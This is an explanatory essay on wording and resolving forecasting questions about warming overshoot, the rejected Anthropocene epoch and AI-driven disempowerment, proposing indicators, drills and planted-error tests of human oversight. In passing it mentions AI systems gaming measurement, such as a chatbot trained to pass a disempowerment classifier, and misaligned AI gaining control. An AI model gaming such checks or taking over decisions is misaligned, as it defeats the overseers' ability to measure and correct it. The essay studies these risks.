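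An overshoot has two crossings, one on the way up and one on the way down, so the ten-year delay in the IPCC's averaging rule applies twice. Averaging also flattens the peak. Suppose that warming follows a smooth, symmetrical arc (a parabola) and spends D years above the limit. A centred 20-year average then spends less time above it:

years above the limit in the average = √(D² − 20²/3)

If D is less than about 11.5, the average never passes the limit at all.

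| Actual years above the limit | Years above it in the average | Upward crossing confirmed, years after it happened | Return confirmed, years after the upward crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | never | never |
| 13 | 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 28 | 11 | 39 |
| 70 | 69 | 10.5 | 79.5 |

In the second row, the overshoot ends six months before anyone can confirm that it began. This is unlikely to happen with 1.5°C, because the overshoot lasts for decades even in UNEP's best case, but the return would be hard to date. If warming fell from 1.8°C in 2050 to 1.5°C in 2100, revising the warming estimate up by 0.1°C would delay the return by about 17 years, whereas the same revision moves the first crossing by less than four years. A question about whether countries reversed their overshoot should use human-induced warming, since volcanic eruptions could bring realised warming below 1.5°C without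 anyone removing carbon.

### Which AI outcomes can be reversed

Overshoot is a useful category for AI outcomes if the indicator can move back across the threshold, but its return is weak evidence about the damage unless the damage rises and falls with the indicator.

| Outcome | Can the indicator return? | Does the damage return with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer beginners hired in one occupation | Yes, when employers resume hiring | Mostly, if they later hire extra people |
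| Fewer medical scans read by people | Yes, for example after a new law | Doubtful, because skills may be lost |
| Officials rarely overrule an AI system | Yes, after a change of rules | Doubtful, if they can no longer judge cases unaided |

A hiring slump is the easiest case. Suppose an occupation has 400,000 workers, and each year 10,000 retire and 10,000 beginners replace them. Employers adopt AI, hire only 6,000 beginners a year for three years, then find that they need more people and go back to hiring 10,000. Hiring has fully recovered, but the workforce stays at 388,000. Hiring is like emissions and the workforce is like temperature, because returning the yearly flow to normal only stops the shortfall from growing. To close it, employers would have to hire more than 10,000 beginners a year. At 11,000 a year, that would take 12 years.

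Even then, the 12,000 people who missed out may not benefit. Some will have settled into other careers, and people who start work during a slump often earn less for years.

It is less certain that lost skills can be recovered. Suppose radiologists in some country read every scan in 2026, but by 2034 an AI system reads 95% of them alone. After a series of missed tumours, a new law requires a radiologist to read every scan, and the share read by people returns to 100%. The radiologists may now miss more tumours than their predecessors did, because for years they read only one scan in 20. The training programmes may have closed too. Recovery depends on how many experienced teachers remain, which the share of scans read by people does not measure.

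The better indicator is how accurately radiologists read a fixed set of scans without AI, compared with a score recorded before they began relying on it. Institutions are harder to test this way. A union or local newspaper that closes can reopen under the same name without regaining its members, its sources or the public's trust. If such losses also cause further losses, even the simple indicator may never return to its earlier level.

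### Three wordings for three different questions

"Will clerical employment fall 20% below its baseline by 2035?" can mean that it does so at any time, that it is that low at the deadline, or that it stays that low for some minimum period. The answers differ across three invented histories:

| Wording | Below the threshold 2029–2031, then recovery | Below it 2034–2035 | Below it 2029–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
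| Ever exceeds a 20% fall by the end of 2035 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeds a 20% fall in 2035 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeds a 20% fall for at least five consecutive years by the end of 2035 | No | No | Yes |

The argument over the Paris limit is partly about which of the first two wordings to use. Warming will probably exceed 1.5°C within a few years, which would settle the first, but whether it will exceed 1.5°C in 2100 is still open. The COP30 decision is closer to the third wording but doesn't set a maximum number of years.

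"Ever" suits damage that one bad year can cause, but it is also the wording most likely to give a false yes because of noise, so the author should apply it to an average. The averaging period has to be short enough not to hide a real slump. A three-year average misses an arc-shaped fall that lasts less than about 1.7 years. "At the deadline" suits a question about where things end up, although a recession in the final year could decide the answer.

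The minimum-duration wording is usually best for lasting displacement or disempowerment. The author has to specify whether one year back above the threshold restarts the count, and has to leave enough time after the crossing for the full duration to pass. If a five-year spell must be complete by the end of 2035, it has to begin by the start of 2031, so the question would resolve as no even if a permanent fall began in 2032.

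None of the three wordings measures cumulative damage. For the hiring slump, an author could ask whether employers will hire at least 10,000 fewer beginners in total than they would have at the baseline rate. The answer would be yes, because the shortfall was 12,000, even though hiring returned to normal after three years.

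## The rejected Anthropocene epoch and who may declare a transition

Someone has to announce whether a lasting change has happened, however carefully the question is worded. Geologists have a formal procedure for declaring that one stretch of Earth's history has ended and another has begun. In March 2024 they voted under it to reject the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch defined by human influence on the planet.

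### What a new epoch needs

Officially, we live in the Holocene epoch, which began about 11,700 years ago as the last glaciation ended. In 2000 the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed that people had changed the planet so much that the Holocene was over. To add a new epoch to the official time scale, geologists need a start date they can identify in the ground around the world.

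Geologists fix the start of an epoch at a single physical site. Granados Mateo (2026), in *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures*, explains that the site must record a change that happened worldwide at the same time. Geologists call the chosen point in its layers a "golden spike". Those working elsewhere look for the same change in their own rock or mud and treat the layer where it appears as the same age.

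The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which looks after the most recent part of the time scale, set up an Anthropocene Working Group in 2009. The group chose Crawford Lake in Canada, where a new layer of sediment settles every year and researchers can count the layers. The Subcommission's *Working Group on the 'Anthropocene'* lists supporting sites in Japan, China and Poland. At Crawford Lake, plutonium from nuclear weapons tests rises sharply in the layer for 1952. The group wanted to mark the "Great Acceleration", the steep post-war growth in population, industry and pollution, and used plutonium to date it because fallout spread worldwide at about the same time.

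A proposal has to win 60% of the votes in the working group, then in the subcommission, then in its parent, the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS). The ICS statutes (2017) also require at least 60% of members to vote. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) ratifies the result.

| Body | What it voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2019 | Whether to seek a formal unit starting in the mid-20th century | 29 for, 4 against |
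| Subcommission, March 2024 | The finished proposal | 4 for, 12 against, 3 abstentions |
| ICS, March 2024 | Whether to uphold the subcommission's vote | 15 for, 1 abstention, 1 conflict of interest |
| IUGS, March 2024 | Whether to ratify the rejection | Approved |

### An epoch or an event

Supporters of the epoch point to how sharp and widespread the signal is. Eco News' *Global evidence reveals the scale of humanity's imprint in Earth's geology* (2026) describes how 29 scientists reviewed 12 sites on five continents. One of them, Andrea Borsato, says the same signal appears almost simultaneously in very different environments. Borsato's own site, a cave in the Italian Alps, is a partial exception. The soil above it delays or weakens the signal from material that falls from the air, and some of the standard markers were too faint to detect.

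IUGS's *The Anthropocene* (2024) lists three objections to the proposed epoch. Early farming, the industrial revolution and the colonisation of the Americas changed the environment long before 1950. An epoch that began less than a lifetime ago fits badly among units that span thousands or millions of years. And human effects reached different places at different times, so no single date can represent their onset. Jim Clifford, an environmental historian, would look for the transformation in British coalfields, Caribbean sugar plantations and 19th-century railways. Clifford thinks the group settled on the nuclear age because it was looking for a golden spike and bomb tests left a clear trace.

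The objection about length rests on no definite rule, because the statutes set no minimum length for an epoch. Stockholm University's *The case for the Anthropocene Epoch is stronger than the case for the Holocene Epoch* (2025) reports an argument by Alasdair Skelton and Kevin Noone that the same criteria could disqualify the Holocene and several other epochs. A stratigrapher could accept that this is inconsistent and still not want to add another odd case. A better objection is that nobody knows yet what the new epoch would look like. The geologist Renato de Almeida told Eos that the Holocene's plants and animals are still here, and that geologists have always defined epochs in retrospect.

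In *A practical solution* (2021), Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues propose calling the Anthropocene an "event" instead. A geological event can be very long; the Great Oxygenation, when oxygen built up in the early atmosphere, took about 300 million years. An event can also begin at different times in different places, and it needs no golden spike or vote. Martin Head, a vice-chair of the subcommission, objects that this concept brings in social criteria and is always open to reinterpretation. The event seems the better choice for describing several thousand years of human influence, but it can't be used to date a crossing because it has no agreed beginning.

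### The vote and the complaints

The subcommission received the proposal in late October 2023. Its officers extended the discussion by a month, to the end of January, and the ballot closed on 4 March. With 19 ballots cast, the proposal needed 12 votes and got 4. The chairs who cast the 15 votes in the parent commission were confirming that the ballot was valid, not judging the Anthropocene again, so their votes add less support for the rejection than they seem to.

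In 2019, 88% of the working group's votes were for a formal unit starting in the mid-20th century, but only 21% of the subcommission's ballots were later cast for the finished proposal. That proposal also specified the rank, year and site, which may explain part of the drop. New evidence can't explain it, because the group gathered evidence after 2019 to strengthen its case. The two bodies also had different members. People who spend years building the case for an epoch will mostly believe in it, while the subcommission's members are responsible for keeping a whole time scale consistent.

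Jan Zalasiewicz, who chaired the subcommission, and Head did not vote. Both also belonged to the working group. Turner, Waters and colleagues (2024) write that the two did not want to legitimise the process. Johnson (2024), in *Scientific Leaders*, summarises their complaint that 11 of the 16 voters had served longer than the 12 years the statutes allow. That would leave five eligible voters, too few for a valid ballot.

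The term limit is in the statutes, and the IUGS defended the officers' integrity in its statement without addressing the limit. Even so, upholding the complaint would have led to no decision rather than a new epoch, because the statutes require a second round when too few members vote. A weaker complaint is Zalasiewicz's argument, in the full text reproduced by Hill Heat, that the chair could block the ballot because the statutes call the chair the subcommission's leader. But the same article of the statutes makes the secretary responsible for organising votes, and the secretary, Adele Bertini, helped to run this one.

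Zalasiewicz also reports that the union's ethics commission had found that the working group was treated unfairly and had recommended suspending the vote, though it did not examine whether the vote was valid. Subcommission members received the commission's report only after the result was out.

People on both sides had a stake in the outcome. Stanley Finney, then secretary general of IUGS, had co-written the 2021 paper arguing against an epoch. So had Philip Gibbard and Mike Walker, two members who voted no. In a small field most experts have already taken a position, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but it left few neutral people to judge a dispute about procedure.

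### What the geologists did not decide

The voters rejected the Anthropocene's proposed rank as an epoch and its start date, not the claim that people have transformed the planet. In their joint statement, IUGS and ICS call the Anthropocene an "invaluable descriptor" of human impact. Almeida told Eos that everything scientists say about that impact is true and that the problem is calling it an epoch.

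Many people nevertheless took the vote as a denial. Johnson quotes the New York Times headline on whether we are in the human age: "Nope, Scientists Say". The New American's *Scientific Panel Concludes That the Earth Remains in the Holocene Epoch* welcomed the result as a sign that some science does not blame mankind for every evil. A University of Vienna network that supports the concept made much the same mistake when it accused geology's leading bodies of negating the evidence.

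The form of the proposal made this confusion likely. It combined four claims: that the Anthropocene should be a formal unit, that the unit should be an epoch, that it began in 1952 and that Crawford Lake should define it. Anyone who rejected one of them had a reason to vote no. If 80% of members accept each claim and their views on the four are independent, only 41% accept all of them, short of the required 60%. In practice their views are not fully independent, so the effect is smaller, but a body can still reject a package when each part, taken separately, has majority support.

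The two sides in the dispute over the Anthropocene epoch disagreed mainly about what an epoch is for. According to IUGS, voting members thought the evidence from Crawford Lake was already clear and saw no need for more samples. This account doesn't support Rolfes (2026), who in *Classifying Power* calls the rejection formally procedural, on the grounds that the lake did not meet the required standard of evidence. Geoscientist's *Love it or hate it, the Anthropocene is here to stay* is more accurate when it notes that IUGS offered no competing facts.

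The argument has continued since. In September 2026 the journal *Nature Reviews Earth & Environment* published papers from both sides. One again proposes that the Anthropocene began in 1952, according to the Korean news report 정 (2026), *'인류세' 시작은 1952년…인간활동이 지구 대변화 주범이었다*. On 1 October the historian Jürgen Renn and three colleagues called for an independent review of the vote and for publication of the documents behind it, including the ethics report. The Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) reports the replies. Finney maintains that the officers followed the rules and that the working group failed to persuade the voters. Bertini is willing to have the documents examined but says the rejection also has a technical explanation.

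None of this has changed the time scale. Granados Mateo wrote in May 2026 that no proposal to reopen the question had gained traction in the commission. Scientists still use the word "Anthropocene", as Johan Rockström and colleagues do in *We Are in the Anthropocene—Now What?*, a paper described by KopalniaWiedzy.pl. Official recognition may still come late, as it did for the Quaternary. According to Eos, geologists made it an official period only in 2009, decades after they began using the term that way.

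### Who could declare an AI transition

The 1.5°C limit has the opposite problem. Scientists roughly agree on the level of warming, but nobody has the job of declaring that it has passed the limit. The parties to the Paris Agreement could take on that job by consensus, but a consensus text can fail for unrelated reasons, as the main COP31 decision did over fossil fuels. The coral scientists made a declaration without being asked, and critics were free to ignore it.

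A formal declaration is a good way to settle a question if the body making it has a mandate, has fixed its criteria in advance, and is independent of both the outcome and the people arguing for it. The geologists had a mandate and had fixed their voting rules, but they had left room for argument over how long an epoch must be, and their independence was doubtful. There are four obvious candidates to declare an AI transition such as large-scale displacement.

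| Candidate | Mandate | Criteria fixed in advance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical agency | To measure jobs and incomes, not to declare a transition | Yes for the figures, but no threshold | Usually good, though governments fund it |
| Treaty body | None, since no treaty sets a limit | None | Weak, since states would be judging themselves |
| UN scientific panel on AI | To assess evidence | None for a transition | Fair, though members may be judging their own field's claims |
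| A forecasting platform's judges | To resolve one question | Whatever the author wrote | Good if they can't bet on it |

No candidate meets all three conditions. The statistical agency comes closest to meeting the last two, and a question's author can supply the missing threshold. The agency can then publish the figure it would have published anyway, without having to declare a transition. The platform's judges have a mandate, but their verdict binds only the people who forecast on that question, so a ministry could ignore their finding that AI had displaced a country's clerks.

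A scientific panel could gain authority from its track record. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American organisation, has a committee that dates US recessions, and most economists and journalists accept its dates although no law requires them to. The committee can be slow, and did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. A similar committee for job losses caused by AI would have to earn the same kind of trust, ideally by first dating those caused by earlier technologies.

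Disempowerment raises a further difficulty because the institutions that might declare it are among those that could lose influence. If officials came to approve whatever an AI system recommended, they might also approve a report saying that people were still in charge. A declaration that people had lost influence would deserve attention, but the absence of one would be poor evidence that they still had it.

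### When the answer is no for procedural reasons

A question about a declaration also asks whether somebody will propose one, whether the body will vote in time, and whether it will approve. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a transition will have happened by 2035. If it has, there is a 70% chance that someone submits a proposal, then a 60% chance of a vote before the deadline and a 60% chance of approval:

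0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.23

The forecaster should therefore put 23% on a declaration, far below the 90% they put on the transition itself. If the deadline passes without a declaration, they should lower the 90% only to 87%, assuming the body never declares a transition that hasn't happened.

Slow procedures make a "no" even more likely. A working group is supposed to finish within eight years under the commission's statutes, but this one took 14 to submit its proposal. A question written in 2009 with a ten-year deadline would have resolved "no" regardless of what the sediments contained.

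Early reports gave the subcommission's result as 12 to 4 with two abstentions, a count that IBB-CSIC (2024) repeats, while IUGS counts three abstentions. This small difference determines whether at least two-thirds of the ballots went against the proposal, since 12 of 18 meets that threshold and 12 of 19 does not. The result was also in dispute for about two weeks before IUGS announced that the parent commission had upheld it.

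A question writer who still wants to use a declaration should name the last body that has to approve it, and should distinguish a rejection on the merits from a failure to reach any valid decision. Publishing a companion question on the underlying figure, such as clerical employment, also helps, because forecasters can then check their predictions about jobs even if the declaration fails because of a quorum problem.

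## Whether disempowerment can be measured by one number

A companion question about disempowerment would need a number to resolve it, but *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) reports that no widely accepted metric tracks the erosion of human decision-making. Climate scientists do have a scalar indicator, a single number that represents the state of a whole system, and the reasons it works show what an indicator of disempowerment would need.

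### Why temperature can stand for the climate

Temperature has the same unit everywhere, so researchers can average anomalies from Siberia and the Pacific by weighting each region by its area. They don't have to decide how much a degree in one place matters compared with a degree in the other.

Global temperature also follows its main cause closely. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds almost the same amount of warming, no matter when people emit it. This is partly a coincidence, because two effects roughly cancel. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of what people emit.

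Many local changes are nearly proportional to global warming, so attribution teams can model local heat extremes as shifting with global temperature. In its 2021 report, the IPCC expected land to keep warming 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean surface, and extreme daily rainfall to intensify by about 7% per degree of global warming. Where these ratios hold, researchers can estimate local changes from the global figure.

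The relation is weaker for other effects. Average rainfall in a region also depends on air pollution and shifting winds, so two worlds at 1.5°C can have different monsoons. Sea level keeps rising for centuries after temperature levels off. Carbon dioxide itself acidifies the oceans, so spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere could bring the temperature back below 1.5°C while the oceans kept acidifying. The global figure also gives no information about who suffers, which depends partly on things like access to air conditioning.

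One number still works well for temperature because temperatures in different places share a unit, and one cause is strong enough to move most of them together. Whether the parts of people's influence would also move together depends on what would cause people to lose it.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions don't have to care about people to serve them, as long as they can't run without them. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse orders. Cultures that ruin or kill their members tend to die out. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit concludes that we should expect these systems to become less aligned with human interests once human thinking stops being useful to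 them.

People who lose influence in one system can usually fall back on another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for better benefits, and citizens with a hostile government can withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's influence through the economy, the state and culture at the same time. People without wages would depend on the state for income just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. They would also form their political views in a culture that AI systems increasingly produced.

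If influence faded in all three together, one number might describe the loss fairly well, but most of the objections imply that it would not fade that way.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Economic power would become very concentrated, but humanity as a whole would keep it. One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that receiving income is not the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no real say in how the money is spent. The example shows that power can become nominal, but it is less helpful for understanding how this happens, because British kings lost much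 of their power through war and revolution rather than gradually.

The same notes conclude that the convincing versions of the scenario involve either misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not want them to have, or a few people gaining power over the rest. The author guesses that disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The leaders of a few states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. But an AI system may be loyal to a ministry rather than to the minister, and leaders may accept a later loss of control in return for an advantage over rivals now. These objections show that the scenario is possible, but not that it is likely.

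Handing decisions to AI may also be good for people. Someone who hires a competent accountant still controls their money, as long as they can understand the accounts and dismiss the accountant.

A gradual loss gives people time to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the loss worse, and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Some opposition is already visible. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation of AI, and that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Opposition may fail, but it makes a smooth decline across every country and institution less likely.

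An average would not show how influence is distributed among people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges this limitation. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence, or that half the people have lost all of theirs. The second case is close to the concentration of power that critics consider more likely.

### Candidate indicators

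A usable indicator of disempowerment has to be measurable, change as people's influence changes, and be hard to game. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three.

| Candidate | Can anyone measure it? | Does it move with people's influence? | How could someone game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, from national accounts | Partly, since owners and voters have influence without wages | By relabelling pay as profit |
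| Share of decisions delegated to AI | Roughly, through surveys or office records | Weakly, since delegation can help people | By adding a human signature |
| Ability to reverse an AI decision | Yes, through drills | Closely, but only where the drill takes place | By preparing for an announced drill |
| Survey answers about control or trust | Yes | Weakly, since people may not notice a loss | By influencing opinion |
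| Patterns in chatbot use | Mainly by AI companies | For individuals more than for institutions | By training a chatbot to pass the test |

Some of the best recent data is on delegation. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, which could mean that the outputs were good or that nobody checked them properly. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same criticism of adoption figures in general, since people who all use AI to write code may have gained control over their work instead of losing it. The dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* has this problem too, because it collects measures of AI's influence,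 which can grow without people's influence falling by the same amount.

Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the AI's authority is. The same override rate can reflect good or poor oversight. Suppose officials overturn 2% of an AI system's recommendations, and every recommendation they overturn is wrong. If 2% of all its recommendations are wrong, the officials catch every error, but if 10% are wrong, they miss four out of five.

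A better test is to slip in recommendations that officials should reject. If they stop 45 of 50 planted errors, a low override rate is reassuring, but if they stop only ten, they are mostly rubber-stamping. Someone who replied to the post that proposed this test warns that planted errors tend to be the kind testers expect, and that an office may recognise an error and still not act, for example because it fears liability.

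Moon and Boudreaux offer a more formal measure based on decisive coalitions, which are groups large enough to settle a decision if their members agree. They track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle the matter, which gives ten possible minimal coalitions:

| Members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
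|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The people's share of seats falls by the same 20 percentage points at each step, but the number of coalitions they can form to decide without AI falls from ten to four, then to one, then to none. A count of seats would not show how their power to decide changes.

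Even the coalition table doesn't capture what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. If an AI system chooses which three of 20 options the committee sees, all five members can be human and still have little influence over the outcome. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine the 17 options the committee never saw.

The ability to reverse a decision is the measure closest to the definition of disempowerment as a lasting loss. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An unannounced drill could require staff to reopen 100 past cases, decide them without AI and put the new decisions into effect within a month. The score would be the number of cases they complete correctly. This score is expensive to collect and covers only the office that runs the drill.

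Surveys are cheaper, but a stable average can hide large opposing changes. Rutgers reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI acts in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. AI's effect on people's influence is unlikely to have reversed along party lines in under two years, so the answers probably reflect politics more than experience. The sample was also not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population.

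### What chatbot conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large measurement of disempowerment in real conversations. Sharma and McCain work at the AI company Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

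Their definition concerns individuals. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot, decides whether a partner is a bad person, or writes every message in a breakup.

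Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to say so.

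Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, so the overall rate could fall just because more programmers started using Claude. To study change over time, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate rose both overall and within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't be the whole explanation. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

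The ratings also weaken the case for asking people whether they have lost control. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. If a company used satisfaction as its indicator, the indicator could improve as the harm grew.

The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. But on a four-level scale, this counts "moderate" as agreement with "severe", so it doesn't show that the rate of severe cases is accurate. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise. They published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the measurement, but a company that trains its chatbot against the same classifier could improve its score without helping its users.

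Their results are also weak evidence about people's collective influence. A country could hand control of its courts and budget to AI systems while its citizens had healthy conversations with chatbots. The researchers suggest a link, in which teams of people and AI with distorted values outcompete people working alone, but they did not test it.

### How the weights choose the year

Each indicator captures only part of the loss, so one solution is to combine several into a composite index. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose one for the power that groups such as AI companies have over others. They argue that a single figure attracts attention and helps policymakers, as the UN's Human Development Index has done, but they also list measuring power as a single number among the common mistakes in the field. Their design so far is a concept with several dimensions,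 and they would settle its final form through repeated consultation with experts and others affected by AI.

An invented example shows how much a combined score depends on the weights given to its indicators. Each indicator runs from 0 (no loss of influence) to 100 (complete loss). "Income" measures how far labour's share of income has fallen, "decisions" measures how many planted errors officials fail to stop, and "reversal" measures how many cases staff can't reopen and decide without AI.

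| Year | Income | Decisions | Reversal | Composite if income counts for half | Composite if decisions count for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 20 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 72 | 40 | 38 | **51** |
| 4 | 28 | 80 | 56 | 48 | 61 |
| 5 | 36 | 88 | 68 | **57** | 70 |

Each composite gives one indicator half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Income could get half because money pays for food, lawyers and political campaigns. Decisions could get half instead because disempowerment is about who decides, and a pensioner with a comfortable income may have no say in anything. Both weightings are reasonable, but the composite passes 50 in year 5 under one and in year 3 under the other.

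The gap between the composites has a simple form:

difference = weight moved × (decisions score − income score)

In year 4, the difference between the two weightings is 0.25 × (80 − 28) = 13 points. If the indicators moved together, the difference would be close to zero. The choice of weights matters most when the indicators diverge, which is what most critics of the gradual scenario expect.

When a composite crosses a threshold depends on how each score is scaled, as well as on the weights. The income score above reaches 100 only when labour's share has fallen to zero. If 100 meant a fall by half, every income score would double, and the composite that gives income half the weight would pass 50 in year 4 instead of year 5.

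A weighted average also lets a good score make up for a bad one, so high wages could offset people being completely unable to overrule AI. One remedy is to score the influence that remains and take a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and is zero if any score is zero. With income at half the weight, this mean drops below 50 in year 4, again a year before the ordinary average crosses the threshold.

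Anyone who writes a question about a composite should therefore fix the indicators, scales, weights and formula before forecasting begins. This makes the question resolvable, though the weights may still be wrong. A more cautious author could name several sets of weights and count a crossing only when the composite passes 50 under all of them, which in the example happens in year 5. The composite should also come with its separate scores, because an agency can lower it by improving whichever score is easiest to change.

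### Separate limits and the planetary boundaries

In Earth science, the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009, sets separate limits for nine processes that keep the planet stable, rather than combining them into a single score. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* tracks each process with one or two measured quantities, called control variables. Scientists therefore don't have to decide how much fertiliser use is equivalent to the loss of a species.

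The world has exceeded seven of the nine limits: climate change, the living world, land use, fresh water, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and ocean acidification. The ozone layer and air pollution by fine particles remain within their limits. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) repeats the count of seven, and The Daily Star's *How healthy is our planet?* gives earlier counts of three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023.

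The count of exceeded limits has grown partly because scientists measured more. In 2009 they had not yet set a figure for synthetic chemicals, and they later widened the freshwater limit to include soil moisture. They then found that both limits had been exceeded. So two of the four additions since 2009 result at least partly from changes in the assessment, and someone forecasting the count would have had to predict those changes as well as the state of the planet.

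Splitting the system into nine parts still leaves disagreements inside each part. Climate change, for example, has two control variables. One is the concentration of carbon dioxide, with a limit of 350 parts per million and a high-risk line at 450. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* puts the concentration at 423, above the limit but below the high-risk line. The other is the extra heat trapped near the surface, which Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) places deep in the high-risk zone.

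Critics have also questioned the limits themselves. In 2012, the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, objected that six of the nine processes had no known global threshold, because damage from land use or water shortage builds up locally. In 2018, the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that the biodiversity limit lacked evidence and could encourage people to treat losses below it as safe. Defenders answer that the limits mark rising risk rather than a point of sudden collapse. IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn* likewise notes that a breach doesn't mean drastic change overnight. That is a fair defence of the limits as warnings, but it means that experts chose where to put them, as anyone setting limits for disempowerment would have to do.

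### One limit, several or all

If each indicator has its own limit, a rule is still needed to combine the results into an overall answer. With a limit of 50 on each indicator in the example, the decisions indicator crosses in year 2, the reversal indicator crosses in year 4, and the income indicator does not cross within five years. The table adds a second illustration, which assumes that each indicator has a 5% chance of crossing falsely when people have kept their influence and a 70% chance of crossing when they have lost it, and that the indicators' errors are independent.

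| Rule | Answer in the example | Chance of a false yes | Chance of detecting a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one limit crossed | Yes, in year 2 | 14% | 97% |
| At least two of three | Yes, in year 4 | 0.7% | 78% |
| All three | No by year 5 | 0.01% | 34% |

"Any one" suits an early warning, where an unnecessary investigation does little harm compared with a missed loss, but the chance of a false yes rises to 37% with nine indicators instead of three. "All three" matches the full scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy, the state and culture all stop depending on people, provided that each of the three supplies one indicator. It is a poor test for anything less. If a few owners make labour's share irrelevant, or one court system still depends on people, the answer stays no while most people lose their influence.

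Requiring two of three indicators to cross their thresholds is the best default for resolving a question, because it tolerates one faulty indicator and doesn't wait for the last one. But the rule is less reliable when the indicators aren't independent. An exceptional year for one AI company could change both how officials treat recommendations and how often they practise without them, so two crossings might have one cause. Counting indicators also weights them implicitly. If an author splits "decisions" into separate scores for courts and ministries, decisions make up two of four indicators instead of one of three.

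The rule could not resolve a forecasting question today, because labour's share of income is the only one of its measures with a regular official series. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. Until someone runs such audits every year with the same method, whoever writes the question would have to arrange the drills and planted errors before opening it to forecasters.

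## How forecasting platforms have worded and resolved warming questions

Global temperature is tracked in regular official series, which most indicators of disempowerment lack, and forecasters have been predicting it for years. People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, bet play money on Manifold, and submit forecasts for scoring on Metaculus. A yes contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays one dollar if the answer is yes, so a price of 26 cents implies a probability of about 26%.

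### One dataset, several, or a long-term average

Many questions concern a single month or year in a single dataset. Kalshi's *GLBTEMP*, the rulebook for its yearly question about the hottest year on record, uses a NASA table. Solflare's *Will 2026 be the hottest year ever?* reproduces the 2026 rules, which require NASA's figure to exceed both the 2025 value and 1.28°C, NASA's original figure for 2024. These numbers look low because NASA measures warming relative to the 1951–1980 average. Polymarket's *Will 2025 be the hottest year on record?* used the same table, while Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2024* used Berkeley Earth's annual report.

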